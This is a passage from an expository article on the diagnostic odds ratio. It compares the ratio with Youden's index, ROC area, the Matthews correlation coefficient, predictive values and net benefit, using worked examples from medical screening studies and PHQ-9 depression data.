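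A defender of the DOR has a good reply to part of this. Suppose the strict and lenient models are really the retinal model with its threshold moved up or down. All three then use the same scores and separate patients from healthy people equally well, so a measure of separation *should* give them the same value. Youden's index would wrongly suggest that the model itself had become worse. Swets takes a similar view of what an accuracy measure is for. He gives the log odds ratio a "C", ahead of the "D" he gives to accuracy, ordinary kappa and Youden's index, because its curves look more like those of real tests. (He reserves a "B" for measures that also allow for lopsided curves.)

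But this reply works only if changing a test's threshold leaves its DOR unchanged. It also fails for a test whose threshold can't be adjusted. If a clinic must choose between two finished products that report only "positive" or "negative", it can't turn the strict one into the lenient one, so the difference between them is a real difference in performance.

### An odds ratio of 3

*Limitations of the odds ratio* (Pepe, Janes and colleagues, 2004) is the best-known criticism of odds ratios in this field. It responded to a common practice in medical research, where researchers who found a strong association between a disease and a marker, such as a protein in the blood, would then suggest using the marker to predict who had the disease or would develop it.

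An odds ratio of 3 counts as strong in epidemiology. Estrogen replacement therapy, taken without a second hormone, has roughly that odds ratio as a risk factor for cancer of the womb lining. But a marker with the same ratio is a very poor classifier. If it flags 10% of healthy people, their odds of a positive result are 1 to 9. Patients have three times those odds, or 1 to 3, so the marker finds only 25% of them. With a looser threshold and the same odds ratio, finding 80% of patients (odds of 4 to 1) would mean flagging almost 60% of healthy people (odds of 4 to 3). A test that found 80% of patients while flagging only 10% of healthy people would need an odds ratio of 36.

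Like Liu's depression example, these calculations show that an odds ratio considered large for a risk factor is poor for a test. People can accept this and still use the DOR, because a DOR of 3 correctly indicates a weak test.

Pepe and colleagues also make a more damaging claim, which applies to large odds ratios as well as small ones such as the example of 3. Many different pairs of error rates produce the same odds ratio, so even a ratio in the hundreds does not describe how well a marker classifies people.

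### The same odds ratio in men and women

Pepe and colleagues illustrated the second claim with a hypothetical screening marker applied to 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with 100 people in each group having the disease.

| | TP | FN | FP | TN | Sensitivity | False positive rate | DOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 97 | 3 | 54 | 846 | 97% | 6% | 507 |
| Women | 94 | 6 | 27 | 873 | 94% | 3% | 507 |

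The two DORs are exactly equal. Researchers usually check whether a marker works differently in men and women by fitting a logistic regression with an interaction term, which allows the marker's odds ratio to differ between the sexes. Here the interaction would be zero, and a researcher could easily report that sex makes no difference. Yet the marker produces twice as many false positives among healthy men as among healthy women. Pepe and colleagues recommend comparing the error rates directly, using only healthy people for the false positive rate and only patients for sensitivity. A standard chi-squared test on the 54 and 27 false positives gives a *p*-value of 0.002.

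They conclude that the marker performs better in women, at least for screening, because a screening programme has to keep false alarms very low to be affordable and acceptable. That conclusion depends on how rare the disease is. In the table, women have 27 fewer false alarms than men but three more missed cases, or nine fewer false alarms for each extra missed case. If the disease is deadly and treatable, many people would prefer the men's results. If only one person in 1,000 has the disease, screening 100,000 women would produce about 3,000 fewer false alarms than screening 100,000 men, for the same three extra missed cases. The argument for preferring the women's results is then much stronger, but the DOR doesn't help anyone choose in either situation.

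Youden's index doesn't distinguish the men's results from the women's either. Sensitivity is 97% and specificity 94% for men, and the two figures are swapped for women, so the index is 0.91 for both. Replacing the DOR with any other single number that treats the two errors symmetrically would therefore not solve the problem.

Glas and colleagues had conceded the main point a year earlier, and they still recommend sensitivity and specificity when a test is meant to rule a disease in or out. So the two sides disagree less about the mathematics than their papers' titles suggest. The remaining dispute is whether the DOR is a good basis for comparing tests.

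Suzuki (2006), in *Conditional Relative Odds Ratio and Comparison of Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests*, reviews the agreement rate, kappa and the odds ratio, and finds that only the odds ratio is unaffected by prevalence. He concludes that the ratio of two tests' odds ratios is the most appropriate way to compare them. Being unaffected by prevalence is a sound reason to prefer the odds ratio to the other two measures, but it doesn't answer Pepe and colleagues' objection. In their example, the ratio of the two odds ratios is exactly 1 at any prevalence.

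Studies can easily avoid most of the damage by reporting sensitivity and specificity along with the DOR. A clinic needs to know both rates, and nobody can recover them from the DOR alone.

### Odds ratios per unit of a marker

Part of Pepe and colleagues' paper concerns the odds ratio per unit of a continuous marker, such as a concentration, and the figures in that part do not apply to the DOR. Logistic regression gives this per-unit ratio, as it did per year of age in the arrhythmia study, and its value depends on the unit used.

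Pepe and colleagues defined a marker's odds ratio per unit, with one unit equal to two standard deviations among healthy people, and assumed that the marker was normally distributed with the same spread in patients and healthy people. Even with an odds ratio of 16 per unit, a threshold that flags 10% of healthy people misses more than 40% of patients, and one that finds 80% of patients flags about 30% of healthy people. Either threshold gives a yes-or-no test with a DOR of only about 10, so these error rates don't show that a DOR of 16 is worse than the formula implies. Halving the unit would cut the odds ratio per unit from 16 to 4 without changing anyone's classification. The DOR has no unit, so this objection does not apply to it.

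The same caution applies to ratios that compare people with the highest and lowest marker values. In one of the paper's scenarios, people in the top quarter of the marker's range have 4.1 times the odds of disease of people in the bottom quarter. Calling everyone in the top quarter positive finds 45% of patients and flags 25% of healthy people, for a DOR of about 2.5. The ratio of 4.1 is higher because it leaves out everyone in the middle two quarters.

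Another of their examples does matter for the DOR. They took real data on two blood markers for pancreatic cancer, CA 19-9 and CA-125, and asked what the second adds to the first. Although CA-125 had a sizeable odds ratio of 2.54 (*p* = 0.002) in a regression with both markers, adding it to CA 19-9 raised the share of cancers found only from 68% to 71% at a false positive rate of 5%. A conditional DOR has the same limitation, so researchers have to compare error rates with and without a new test to learn how many more patients it would detect.

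### The ROC curve and the area under it

Pepe and colleagues recommend reporting the true and false positive rates for a yes-or-no marker. For a marker that produces a range of values, they recommend the whole ROC curve, which lets a hospital see what it would gain and lose by moving the threshold.

ROC curves also don't depend on the marker's units, because they use only the order of the values. Researchers can therefore compare a protein's concentration in blood with a measurement from a mass spectrometer, even though a one-unit increase means something different for each. In the pancreatic cancer data, the areas under the curves for CA 19-9 and CA-125 differed significantly (*p* < 0.01).

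That area, the AUROC, has become a standard summary for classifiers. Chatterjee, Woodruff and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Only Reporting the Odds Ratio*, call it "pervasive" in the medical literature. Unlike a DOR from one threshold, the AUROC uses every threshold, so developers can't improve it by picking a favorable one.

However, the AUROC is also a single number that hides trade-offs. Glas and colleagues note that it can be read as the average sensitivity across all possible specificities. This average weights a specificity of 5% as heavily as one of 95%, although no hospital would use a test that wrongly flagged 95% of healthy people. If a screening programme can tolerate false alarms in at most 5% of healthy people, 95% of the ROC graph's width is irrelevant to it.

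Two models with the same AUROC can therefore differ greatly in the part of the ROC curve that matters. Suppose both have an AUROC of 0.90 and produce normally distributed scores, but patients' scores are as spread out as healthy people's in model A and twice as spread out in model B.

| False positive rate | Sensitivity of model A | Sensitivity of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 61% |
| 40% | 94% | 90% |

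Model B finds twice as many patients at the strict threshold and slightly fewer at the loose one. B is much better for screening a large healthy population, but the AUROC shows no difference. Pepe and colleagues say that comparing curves over a relevant range of false positive rates is probably more appropriate for screening markers than comparing the full areas. Someone then has to decide which range is relevant, which restores some of the judgement that the single number was supposed to remove.

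Comparing AUROCs can also miss differences when studies are small. In data on prostate-specific antigen, a blood marker for prostate cancer, Pepe and colleagues found no significant difference in AUROC between men under 65 and older men (*p* = 0.44). With 71 cases and 70 controls split between two age groups, only a large difference was likely to reach significance.

### Tests that give only a label

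A more practical limitation of the AUROC is that it needs scores. A radiologist who writes "no sign of cancer" supplies only one point on the ROC graph, not a curve, and so does a language model that reads a case description and replies with a diagnosis.

Researchers sometimes draw an ROC curve from a single point by joining it to the two corners with straight lines. The area under those lines is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it is Youden's index on another scale, as Swets's analysis implies. For the three models with a DOR of 81, the area would be 0.90, 0.74 and 0.72. If the three were one model at different thresholds, it would have only one true AUROC, and at least two of these figures would be wrong. An AUROC calculated from labels is best read as a summary of two error rates.

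Evaluators can often get scores by asking for them. A radiologist can rate her confidence on a five-point scale, and a language model can state a probability or answer the same question many times, with the share of positive answers used as the score. But this may test a different procedure from the one used in practice. A radiologist's confidence ratings in a study don't show how confident she would need to be to call a real patient's scan positive, and a model's stated probabilities may not match the labels it gives when asked only for a label.

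The DOR can be calculated from the four counts alone, so it is available when the AUROC is not. This is useful for comparing human readers with AI systems that return only a diagnosis. But sensitivity and specificity can be calculated from the same counts, and they also show which kinds of errors each reader makes.

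## The case for measures that depend on prevalence

A patient who receives a positive result wants to know whether she is ill. The answer depends on how common the disease is among people like her, so she can't get it from a measure that doesn't depend on prevalence. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) makes the same point about classifiers in general, arguing that the rates of correct classification within each class describe performance only partially because they don't change with prevalence.

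### Predictive values

The DOR fixes the product of the odds that a positive result is correct and the odds that a negative result is correct, but it leaves open how large each one is. The retinal, strict and lenient models all have a DOR of 81. In a population of 10,000 people with a prevalence of 1%, they would give these results:

| Model | True positives | False positives | PPV | Odds that a positive is correct | NPV | Odds that a negative is correct |
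|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal (90%/90%) | 90 | 990 | 8.3% | 0.091 | 99.89% | 891 |
| Strict (50%/98.8%) | 50 | 121 | 29% | 0.41 | 99.49% | 196 |
| Lenient (99%/45%) | 99 | 5,445 | 1.8% | 0.018 | 99.98% | 4,455 |

A specialist would have to examine 12 people flagged by the retinal model to find one patient, compared with three or four flagged by the strict model and 56 flagged by the lenient one. The NPVs are almost equal, but the risk of disease among people the models clear also differs greatly. About one in 197 people cleared by the strict model has the disease, compared with one in 4,456 cleared by the lenient model.

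Knowing the prevalence as well as the DOR would not be enough to work out these figures. The formula for the PPV needs both error rates:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Predictive values have the opposite weakness, since they mean little without the prevalence at which they were measured. The retinal model's PPV is 8.3% here, but it was 50% at a prevalence of 10%.

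A measure that changes with prevalence can still be a poor one, and accuracy is an example. Baygin and colleagues describe a population of 10,000 people that includes 100 patients. A rule that calls everyone healthy is 99.0% accurate, while a screening model that finds 80 of the patients is only 94.9% accurate, although its DOR is 76.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Researchers who want a single number that reflects prevalence often choose the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between predicted and true labels:

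MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the labels have no relation to the disease. The retinal model's MCC is 0.62 at 10% prevalence and 0.26 at 1%.

Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) explain the difference in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*. For any test better than chance, the MCC is the geometric mean of Youden's index and markedness (PPV plus NPV minus 1). When prevalence falls from 10% to 1%, the retinal model's Youden's index stays at 0.80, but its markedness drops from 0.49 to 0.08.

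They also write the MCC as the square root of sensitivity × specificity × PPV × NPV, minus the square root of the product of the four matching error rates. The best argument for the MCC follows from this form. The subtracted term is never negative and none of the four rates can exceed 1, so each rate is at least the MCC squared. An MCC of 0.9 therefore guarantees that sensitivity, specificity, PPV and NPV are all at least 81%. Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, call this property the measure's key asset and object that the AUROC contains no information about predictive values. A finite DOR, however high, doesn't guarantee a minimum for any of the four rates.

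### The study that rated the DOR highly

The argument over the DOR and the MCC began with a study that predicted the toxicity of chemicals. In *Multi-Level Comparison of Machine Learning Classifiers and Their Performance Metrics*, Rácz, Bajusz and Héberger (2019) trained 11 kinds of classifier on three datasets and ranked the classifiers by each of 28 metrics. They then measured how far each ranking was from a consensus of all the metrics. The DOR and markedness were among the three closest, and the researchers recommended them. The MCC was among the metrics whose rankings differed most between balanced and unbalanced data.

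This is evidence that the DOR tends to agree with other metrics, but agreement doesn't make the DOR right. If many of the 28 metrics share a defect, the consensus will have it too.

The finding about balance doesn't show how a metric responds when a finished model is applied to data with a different share of positive cases. Rácz and colleagues retrained the classifiers on balanced data, so the models themselves changed. This probably explains why sensitivity was among the most affected metrics and markedness among the least, even though prevalence changes markedness and doesn't change sensitivity if a model treats each class as before. The external test sets had the same composition in both designs, so only the training data differed there.

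Chicco, Starovoitov and Jurman (2021) wrote *The Benefits of the Matthews Correlation Coefficient* because the DOR's high rating surprised them. They rescaled the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) and the DOR to run from 0 to 1, using (MCC + 1)/2 and DOR/(DOR + 1), and calculated both for all 4,249,560 possible confusion matrices with 5 to 100 cases and at least one false positive and one false negative. The correlation between the rescaled measures was 0.95.

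That agreement is weaker than it sounds. The calculation gives every possible table equal weight, including all those worse than chance, and the two measures always agree on whether a table is better or worse than chance. This alone produces a high correlation. The rescaled DOR also barely varies among good classifiers. Chicco, Starovoitov and Jurman emphasize how widely the points scatter, and they chose two examples where the measures disagree.

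### An example with two negative cases

The first example has about a million positive cases and only two negative ones:

| | Truly positive | Truly negative |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled positive | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Labelled negative | 1,000 | 1 |

The DOR is (1,000,000 × 1)/(1 × 1,000) = 1,000, or 0.999 on the rescaled version, which suggests a nearly perfect classifier. The MCC is 0.02. Chicco, Starovoitov and Jurman favor the MCC and describe the predictions as similar to random guessing. They note that specificity is only 50% and that the NPV is very low (about 0.1%).

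The description is wrong, even though the data include only two cases that are actually negative. The model labels about one case in 1,000 negative. If it did so at random, it would correctly label at least one of those two cases only about 0.2% of the time. Foulle also shows that any two-class model with a DOR above 1 performs better than chance.

The bigger problem is that the DOR depends on a single case. It would be 0 if the model had mislabelled both negatives and infinite if it had labelled both correctly. The usual formula gives a 95% interval from about 62 to 16,000, and even that overstates the precision of the data, because two cells contain only one case each. An exact interval for the specificity runs from 1% to 99%.

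The MCC avoids this instability only because it hardly responds to the two negatives. It would be 0.00 if the model got both wrong and 0.04 if it got both right. A model with 99.9% sensitivity and no false positives would still look useless by this measure, because its 1,000 false negatives would far outnumber its two true negatives.

The example nevertheless exposes a real weakness of the DOR, which doesn't depend on the small numbers. Suppose there were a million negative cases and the model mislabelled half of them. Specificity would still be 50% and the DOR still 1,000, now with a narrow interval. The LR+ is 0.999/0.5, or about 2, and the LR− is 0.001/0.5, or about 0.002. A positive result only doubles the odds of disease, while a negative result divides them by 500. Dividing one ratio by the other gives a huge number, although only the negative results are worth much. A clinic could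 use such a test to rule a disease out but would learn little from a positive result. (The MCC in this larger dataset would be 0.58, with exactly the same error rates.)

The second example is more favorable to the DOR. There are 1,100,000 positive cases and 11 negative ones, and the model labels 100,000 of the positives and one of the negatives correctly. The DOR is 0.01, and Chicco, Starovoitov and Jurman complain that it does not reflect the high PPV of 99.99%. But the PPV is high only because 99.999% of the cases are positive. A positive label makes the odds that a case is negative ten times *higher*, so the model is worse than useless and a DOR below 1 is appropriate.

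### Good models on unbalanced data

A metric that falls with prevalence can also make a good model look bad. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman themselves give the example of a test with 99% sensitivity and 95% specificity, which has an MCC of only 0.136 when one person in 1,000 is ill. They warn readers not to mistake this for random guessing, but two of them made that mistake a few weeks later in the paper on the DOR. A positive result raises the probability of disease about 19-fold, to 2%, so the test could still be useful for picking out people who need a second examination.

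The problem is worse when researchers compare models from different studies, as another of their examples shows:

| Model | Sensitivity and specificity | Prevalence in its own study | MCC in its own study | MCC at 50% prevalence | MCC at 5% prevalence | DOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% and 70% | 50% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.4 |
| B | 80% and 80% | 5% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 16 |

A reader comparing the published MCCs would choose A, but B makes fewer errors of both kinds and has the higher MCC whenever the two models are tested at the same prevalence. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman recommend Youden's index for such comparisons. The DOR also ranks B first. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024) lists dependence on prevalence as a drawback of the MCC because it hinders comparison across datasets. Foulle raises a similar objection to PPV with the example of copying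 the negative cases.

This objection is decisive when the share of patients in a test set is arbitrary, as in a case-control study. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman say that it might then be best to ignore the MCC and the predictive values. But the problem comes from using the wrong prevalence. Anyone who knows the sensitivity and specificity can calculate a PPV or an MCC for the clinic where the test will be used from the prevalence there, provided that the error rates stay the same.

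They also question whether the MCC measures distance from guessing, using the example of a yes-or-no exam. A student copies half the answers from the professor's sheet and guesses the rest. Her Youden's index is always 0.5, the share she copied, but her MCC can differ from that, and her DOR varies more. If half of the right answers are "yes" and she guesses "yes" on half of the remaining questions, the MCC is 0.50 and the DOR is 9. If she guesses "yes" on only a tenth of them, the MCC is 0.55 and the DOR is 23, though she copied the same share of answers.

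### Net benefit

Even at the right prevalence, a PPV or an MCC doesn't include how much harm each error does. Net benefit, a measure that some medical researchers use, adds this through a risk threshold *p*. This is the probability of disease at which a patient would be equally content to have further examination or to skip it. Someone who wants an examination only if her risk is above 5% is in effect accepting up to 19 unnecessary examinations for each case found, since 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Net benefit uses those odds to convert false positives into the same units as true positives:

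net benefit = TP/N − [p/(1 − p)] × FP/N

where N is the number of people tested. At a threshold of 5%, each false positive costs 1/19 of a true positive. At 1% prevalence, the retinal model finds 90 patients per 10,000 people with 990 false alarms, so its net benefit is 90 − 990/19, or about 38 true positives per 10,000 people (0.0038 by the formula). The strict model finds only 50 patients but has 121 false alarms, which gives 50 − 121/19, or about 44. The two models have the same DOR, and at this prevalence and threshold the strict one is slightly better.

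The next table adds the lenient model, two policies that need no test, and a clinic with ten times the prevalence. The threshold is still 5%, and all figures are net true positives per 10,000 people.

| Policy | 1% prevalence | 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal model | 38 | 853 |
| Strict model | 44 | 494 |
| Lenient model | −188 | 729 |
| Examine everyone | −421 | 526 |
| Examine no one | 0 | 0 |

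The DOR of both models stays at 81 as prevalence rises, but their usefulness changes. At 1% prevalence, the lenient model does more harm than good. At 10%, it is clearly useful, and the strict model becomes worse than examining everyone because it misses half of a much larger number of patients.

The result also depends on the threshold. At 1% prevalence, the retinal model finds 40 more patients than the strict one and causes about 869 more false alarms, or about 22 for each extra patient. A programme willing to accept more than that should prefer the retinal model. That corresponds to a threshold below about 4.4%, which is close enough to 5% that reasonable people could choose either model. Researchers can address this by reporting net benefit over a range of thresholds. The net benefit formula also leaves out the cost and discomfort of the test, so a small positive value doesn't prove that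 testing is worthwhile.

### Expected cost and hidden weights

Net benefit is a version of an older idea from decision theory. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, argues that evaluators should state what each kind of error costs and calculate the average cost per case. If correct results cost nothing, this is

expected cost = C(FN) × prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) + C(FP) × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

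where C(FN) is the cost of a missed case and C(FP) the cost of a false alarm. With C(FN) set to 1 and C(FP) to p/(1 − p), net benefit equals prevalence minus expected cost. The two measures therefore rank tests identically at any given prevalence.

Ferrer prefers to divide the test's expected cost by the expected cost of the better policy that ignores the test. Here, the two such policies are examining everyone and examining no one. A result above 1 means the clinic would do better without the test. At 1% prevalence and the 5% threshold, the retinal model scores 0.62, the strict one 0.56 and the lenient one 2.9.

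The prevalence in this formula doesn't have to come from the test set either. Evaluators can enter the prevalence they expect in practice and compare two models from different studies at the same prevalence and costs. This answers the complaint about unbalanced datasets.

Ferrer's main objection to the usual metrics is that they weight the two kinds of error in a way that their users didn't choose. Kraemer raised the same objection to measures of risk factors. Accuracy weights all errors equally. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, weights each error in inverse proportion to how common the true class is. The MCC is harder to justify, because at a given Youden's index it is higher when a model's decisions are more lopsided. In one of Ferrer's examples, with 500 cases in each class, a model that makes 125 errors of each kind has an MCC of 0.50. A model that makes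 250 errors of one kind and none of the other has an MCC of 0.58, whichever kind it is. The DOR increases even more with lopsidedness, from 9 for the first model to infinity for the second.

*The Optimal Ranking Tradeoffs Between Two Ranking Scores in Two-Class Classification* (Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) makes such weights explicit for a family of scores. Each score is the weighted sum of the correct results divided by the weighted sum of all results, and the user can set the weights for true negatives, false positives, false negatives and true positives. Accuracy gives all four a weight of 1. PPV gives 1 to true and false positives and 0 to true and false negatives, so it ignores missed cases. When prevalence is fixed, balanced accuracy also belongs to the family, and Cohen's kappa ranks models in the same order as one of its scores.

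No fixed set of weights reproduces the DOR's ranking. At a given prevalence, every score in this family has straight lines of equal value on the ROC graph, whereas the lines for the DOR and the MCC are curved. The number of false alarms that the DOR treats as equal to one missed case therefore changes from one test to the next, as it did between the strict and lenient models.

One practical reason people still use metrics with built-in weights is that someone who runs a public benchmark often doesn't know what its readers will use the models for. Piérard and colleagues acknowledge that choosing weights remains delicate in that situation. Picking the DOR or the MCC still means choosing weights, but a benchmark can leave that choice to its readers by publishing both error rates.

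A simulation by Baygin and colleagues illustrates how much the choice can matter. They chose five thresholds for one classifier and applied them to 2,000 new cases with a prevalence of 10%, weighting a missed case 20 times as heavily as a false alarm. The DORs and MCCs below are calculated from their results.

| Rule for choosing the threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | DOR | MCC | Cost per 1,000 cases |
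|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of at least 95% | 95% | 80.7% | 79 | 0.51 | 274 |
| Lowest cost in earlier data | 92% | 86.7% | 75 | 0.58 | 280 |
| Highest Youden's index | 89% | 90.2% | 75 | 0.62 | 308 |
| Default of 0.5 | 82% | 94.0% | 71 | 0.67 | 414 |
| Highest F1 score | 78% | 96.3% | 92 | 0.71 | 474 |

Of the five thresholds, the one with the highest DOR also has the highest cost. The MCC takes prevalence into account but is an even worse guide, because it rises with cost across all five. It is highest where false alarms are rarest, but with these costs missed cases matter far more. A programme that chose its threshold by either measure would miss 22 of every 100 patients, compared with 5 at the threshold with the lowest cost.

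## Whether the ratio stays the same when the threshold moves

The strict and lenient models with a DOR of 81 could be the retinal model at other thresholds only if moving the threshold leaves the DOR unchanged. Glas and colleagues describe the DOR as reasonably constant over a large range of thresholds but rising steeply where sensitivity or specificity becomes extreme. How closely a model follows this pattern depends on how its scores are distributed among patients and among healthy people.

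### Logistic scores

The DOR is exactly constant when the scores in both groups follow logistic distributions of equal spread. A logistic distribution is a symmetric bell curve that looks much like the normal one but has heavier tails. If its centre is m and its scale is s, the share of people scoring above a threshold c is

1 / (1 + exp[(c − m)/s])

which makes the odds of a positive result exp[(m − c)/s]. With m₁ as the centre for patients and m₀ as the centre for healthy people, the log DOR is the difference between the two log odds:

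log DOR = (m₁ − c)/s − (m₀ − c)/s = (m₁ − m₀)/s

The threshold cancels, leaving only the distance between the groups in units of s (about 0.55 standard deviations each). For the retinal model, the distance is 4.39 units, or about 2.4 standard deviations.

If the healthy centre is at 0 and the patients' centre is at 4.39, with s equal to 1, a threshold halfway between them gives patients odds of 9 to 1 of testing positive and healthy people odds of 1 to 9, as in the original example. Raising the threshold to 4.39 divides both odds by 9. Half the patients and one healthy person in 82 then test positive, as with the strict model. Lowering the threshold to −0.20 produces the lenient model.

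The raw scores don't have to look logistic. Because only their order affects the ROC curve, it is enough that some order-preserving rescaling would make both groups logistic with equal spread. *Transformation models for ROC analysis* (2022) builds a family of curves on this idea. The user picks a standard distribution F and a shift δ between the groups, and the curve is

sensitivity = 1 − F(F⁻¹(1 − FPR) − δ)

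If F is logistic, exp(δ) is the DOR and the formula reduces to the curve of constant DOR given earlier. Integrating that curve over false positive rates from 0 to 1 gives the area:

AUROC = DOR × (DOR − 1 − ln DOR) / (DOR − 1)²

A DOR of 13 gives an area of 13 × (12 − 2.565)/144 = 0.85, and a DOR of 24 gives 24 × (23 − 3.178)/529 = 0.90. Both match the figures Glas and colleagues quote. The retinal model's DOR of 81 gives 0.957. Joining single points to the corners with straight lines gave areas of 0.90, 0.74 and 0.72 for the retinal, strict and lenient versions, which are all too low if the scores are logistic.

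The DOR stays constant only if the two logistic distributions have the same spread. If their scales differ, with s₁ for patients and s₀ for healthy people, the log DOR changes linearly with the threshold c, with slope 1/s₀ − 1/s₁. Hajian-Tilaki found this pattern in 2018 when comparing ways of choosing a threshold. For example, if patients' scores are twice as spread out as healthy people's, raising the threshold by s₀ multiplies the DOR by 1.65, regardless of the starting threshold.

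### Normal scores

Suppose instead that the scores are normal in both groups, with equal variance and means two standard deviations apart. The AUROC is 0.92 whatever the threshold, but the DOR changes:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's index | DOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint between the means | 84% | 84% | 0.68 | 28 |
| Half an SD above the midpoint | 69% | 93% | 0.62 | 31 |
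| Patients' mean | 50% | 97.7% | 0.48 | 43 |
| One SD above patients' mean | 16% | 99.87% | 0.16 | 140 |
| Two SDs above patients' mean | 2.3% | 99.997% | 0.02 | 735 |

A threshold below the midpoint gives the same DOR as one equally far above it, with sensitivity and specificity swapped. The test in the last row misses almost every patient with the condition, yet its DOR is 26 times the DOR at the midpoint.

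The DOR changes with the threshold when scores are normal because the normal distribution has thin tails. As a threshold rises through logistic scores, the odds of a positive result shrink by the same factor at every step. With normal scores, the factor grows with distance from the mean. At the patients' mean, which is two standard deviations above the healthy mean, the log odds of a positive result fall at a rate of 1.6 per standard deviation among patients and 2.4 among healthy people. The odds in the denominator of the DOR therefore shrink faster than those in the numerator, and the DOR rises. The two rates match only at the midpoint between the means.

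Böhning, Holling and Patilea (2011), in *A limitation of the diagnostic-odds ratio in determining an optimal cut-off value*, proved that for two normal distributions with equal variances the log DOR is a convex function of the threshold. Its graph is bowl-shaped and, by symmetry, lowest at the midpoint between the means. Between the means, convexity follows from the changing rates just described. As the threshold rises from the healthy mean towards the patients' mean, the log odds of a positive result fall faster and faster for healthy people and more and more slowly for patients.

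The better the test, the more the DOR changes as the threshold moves, so "reasonably constant" is a fair description only for weaker tests. When the two groups' means are one standard deviation apart, the DOR is 5.0 with the threshold at the midpoint and 5.3 with it at either mean, a difference too small to notice in real data. At two standard deviations, the DOR rises from 28 to 43, and at three, from 195 to 740.

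The defence of the DOR as a measure of separation depends on the shape of the score distributions, which is hard to check. If the retinal model's scores were normal with equal variance, raising the threshold until specificity reached 98.8% would leave a sensitivity of 62%, not 50%, and the DOR would be about 134. To tell the two shapes apart, researchers would need many patients and healthy people with unusual scores, and few studies have enough of them.

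### A depression questionnaire

The PHQ-9 is a nine-item questionnaire about symptoms of depression, with a total score from 0 to 27. *Reliability and validity of the Thai version of the PHQ-9* (Lotrakul, Sumrithe and Saipanish, 2008) compared it with a structured diagnostic interview in 279 patients at a family practice clinic in Bangkok, 19 of whom had major depression. The DORs below come from the counts at each cut-off, which were recovered from the published rates and likelihood ratios.

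| Cut-off | Cases found (of 19) | False alarms (of 260) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's index | DOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 | 136 | 95% | 48% | 0.42 | 16 |
| 7 | 18 | 116 | 95% | 55% | 0.50 | 22 |
| 8 | 17 | 91 | 89% | 65% | 0.54 | 16 |
| 9 | 16 | 59 | 84% | 77% | 0.62 | 18 |
| 10 | 14 | 38 | 74% | 85% | 0.59 | 16 |
| 11 | 13 | 29 | 68% | 89% | 0.57 | 17 |
| 12 | 13 | 25 | 68% | 90% | 0.59 | 20 |
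| 13 | 12 | 16 | 63% | 94% | 0.57 | 26 |
| 14 | 9 | 10 | 47% | 96% | 0.44 | 23 |
| 15 | 7 | 7 | 37% | 97% | 0.34 | 21 |

These data strongly support a stable DOR. Sensitivity falls from 95% to 37% while the DOR stays between 16 and 26 with no clear trend. The mean scores were 13.2 in people with depression and 6.0 in the rest, about 3.1 scale units apart. The logistic formula predicts a DOR of 22 from that distance, which is within the observed range.

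But the study is too small to show that the DOR is constant. With 19 cases, the 95% interval for the DOR runs from about 4 to 70 at a cut-off of 8, and from about 9 to 75 at 13. Two normal distributions with the same means and an averaged spread would produce DORs from about 16 to 26 over these cut-offs, the same range as observed. The data therefore fit a U-shaped curve about as well as a constant DOR.

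Cut-offs with the same DOR can also differ in ways that matter to a clinic. The DOR is 16.4 at cut-offs of 6 and 10, but a cut-off of 6 misses one person with depression and flags 136 people without it, while a cut-off of 10 misses five and flags 38.

Evidence from a much larger dataset is more mixed on whether the DOR stays the same. Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*, pooled individual records of 44,503 people from 100 studies and estimated sensitivity and specificity at every cut-off from 5 to 15. They made separate estimates for three kinds of reference standard: semistructured interviews, which trained clinicians conduct; fully structured interviews, which need no clinical judgement; and the MINI, a brief structured interview that Lotrakul and colleagues also used. The DORs below are calculated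 from the pooled rates.

| Cut-off | Semistructured interview | MINI | Other fully structured interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55 | 36 | 16 |
| 6 | 51 | 24 | 16 |
| 8 | 33 | 23 | 14 |
| 10 | 32 | 23 | 13 |
| 12 | 27 | 21 | 14 |
| 15 | 26 | 22 | 15 |

With fully structured interviews, the DOR hardly changes as the cut-off rises. With the MINI, it is flat from a cut-off of 6 upwards, although sensitivity drops from 92% to 40% over that range. With semistructured interviews, which come closest to a clinical diagnosis, the DOR falls by half. Rounding can't explain the whole decline, but it does make the highest DOR unreliable. A sensitivity of 98% could be anything from 97.5% to 98.5%, which alone allows DORs from 44 to 74.

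The steady fall in the DOR matches neither the flat line nor the symmetric bowl, probably because scores among people without depression are skewed. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) reports from the same collection of studies that scores were roughly normal among people with depression, but that most people without it scored very low and a minority scored much higher. That minority still produces false positives at high cut-offs, which lowers the DOR there.

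### Choosing a threshold by the highest DOR

Böhning and colleagues wrote their paper because researchers commonly chose the threshold with the highest DOR. A convex function on an interval always has its maximum at one of the ends. With normal scores of equal variance, the DOR therefore keeps rising as the threshold moves away from the midpoint, where the two groups are best balanced, and towards flagging almost nobody or almost everybody. No threshold maximises it. With logistic scores of equal spread, every threshold gives the same DOR. With logistic scores of unequal spread, the log DOR follows a straight line, so the highest DOR is again at one end.

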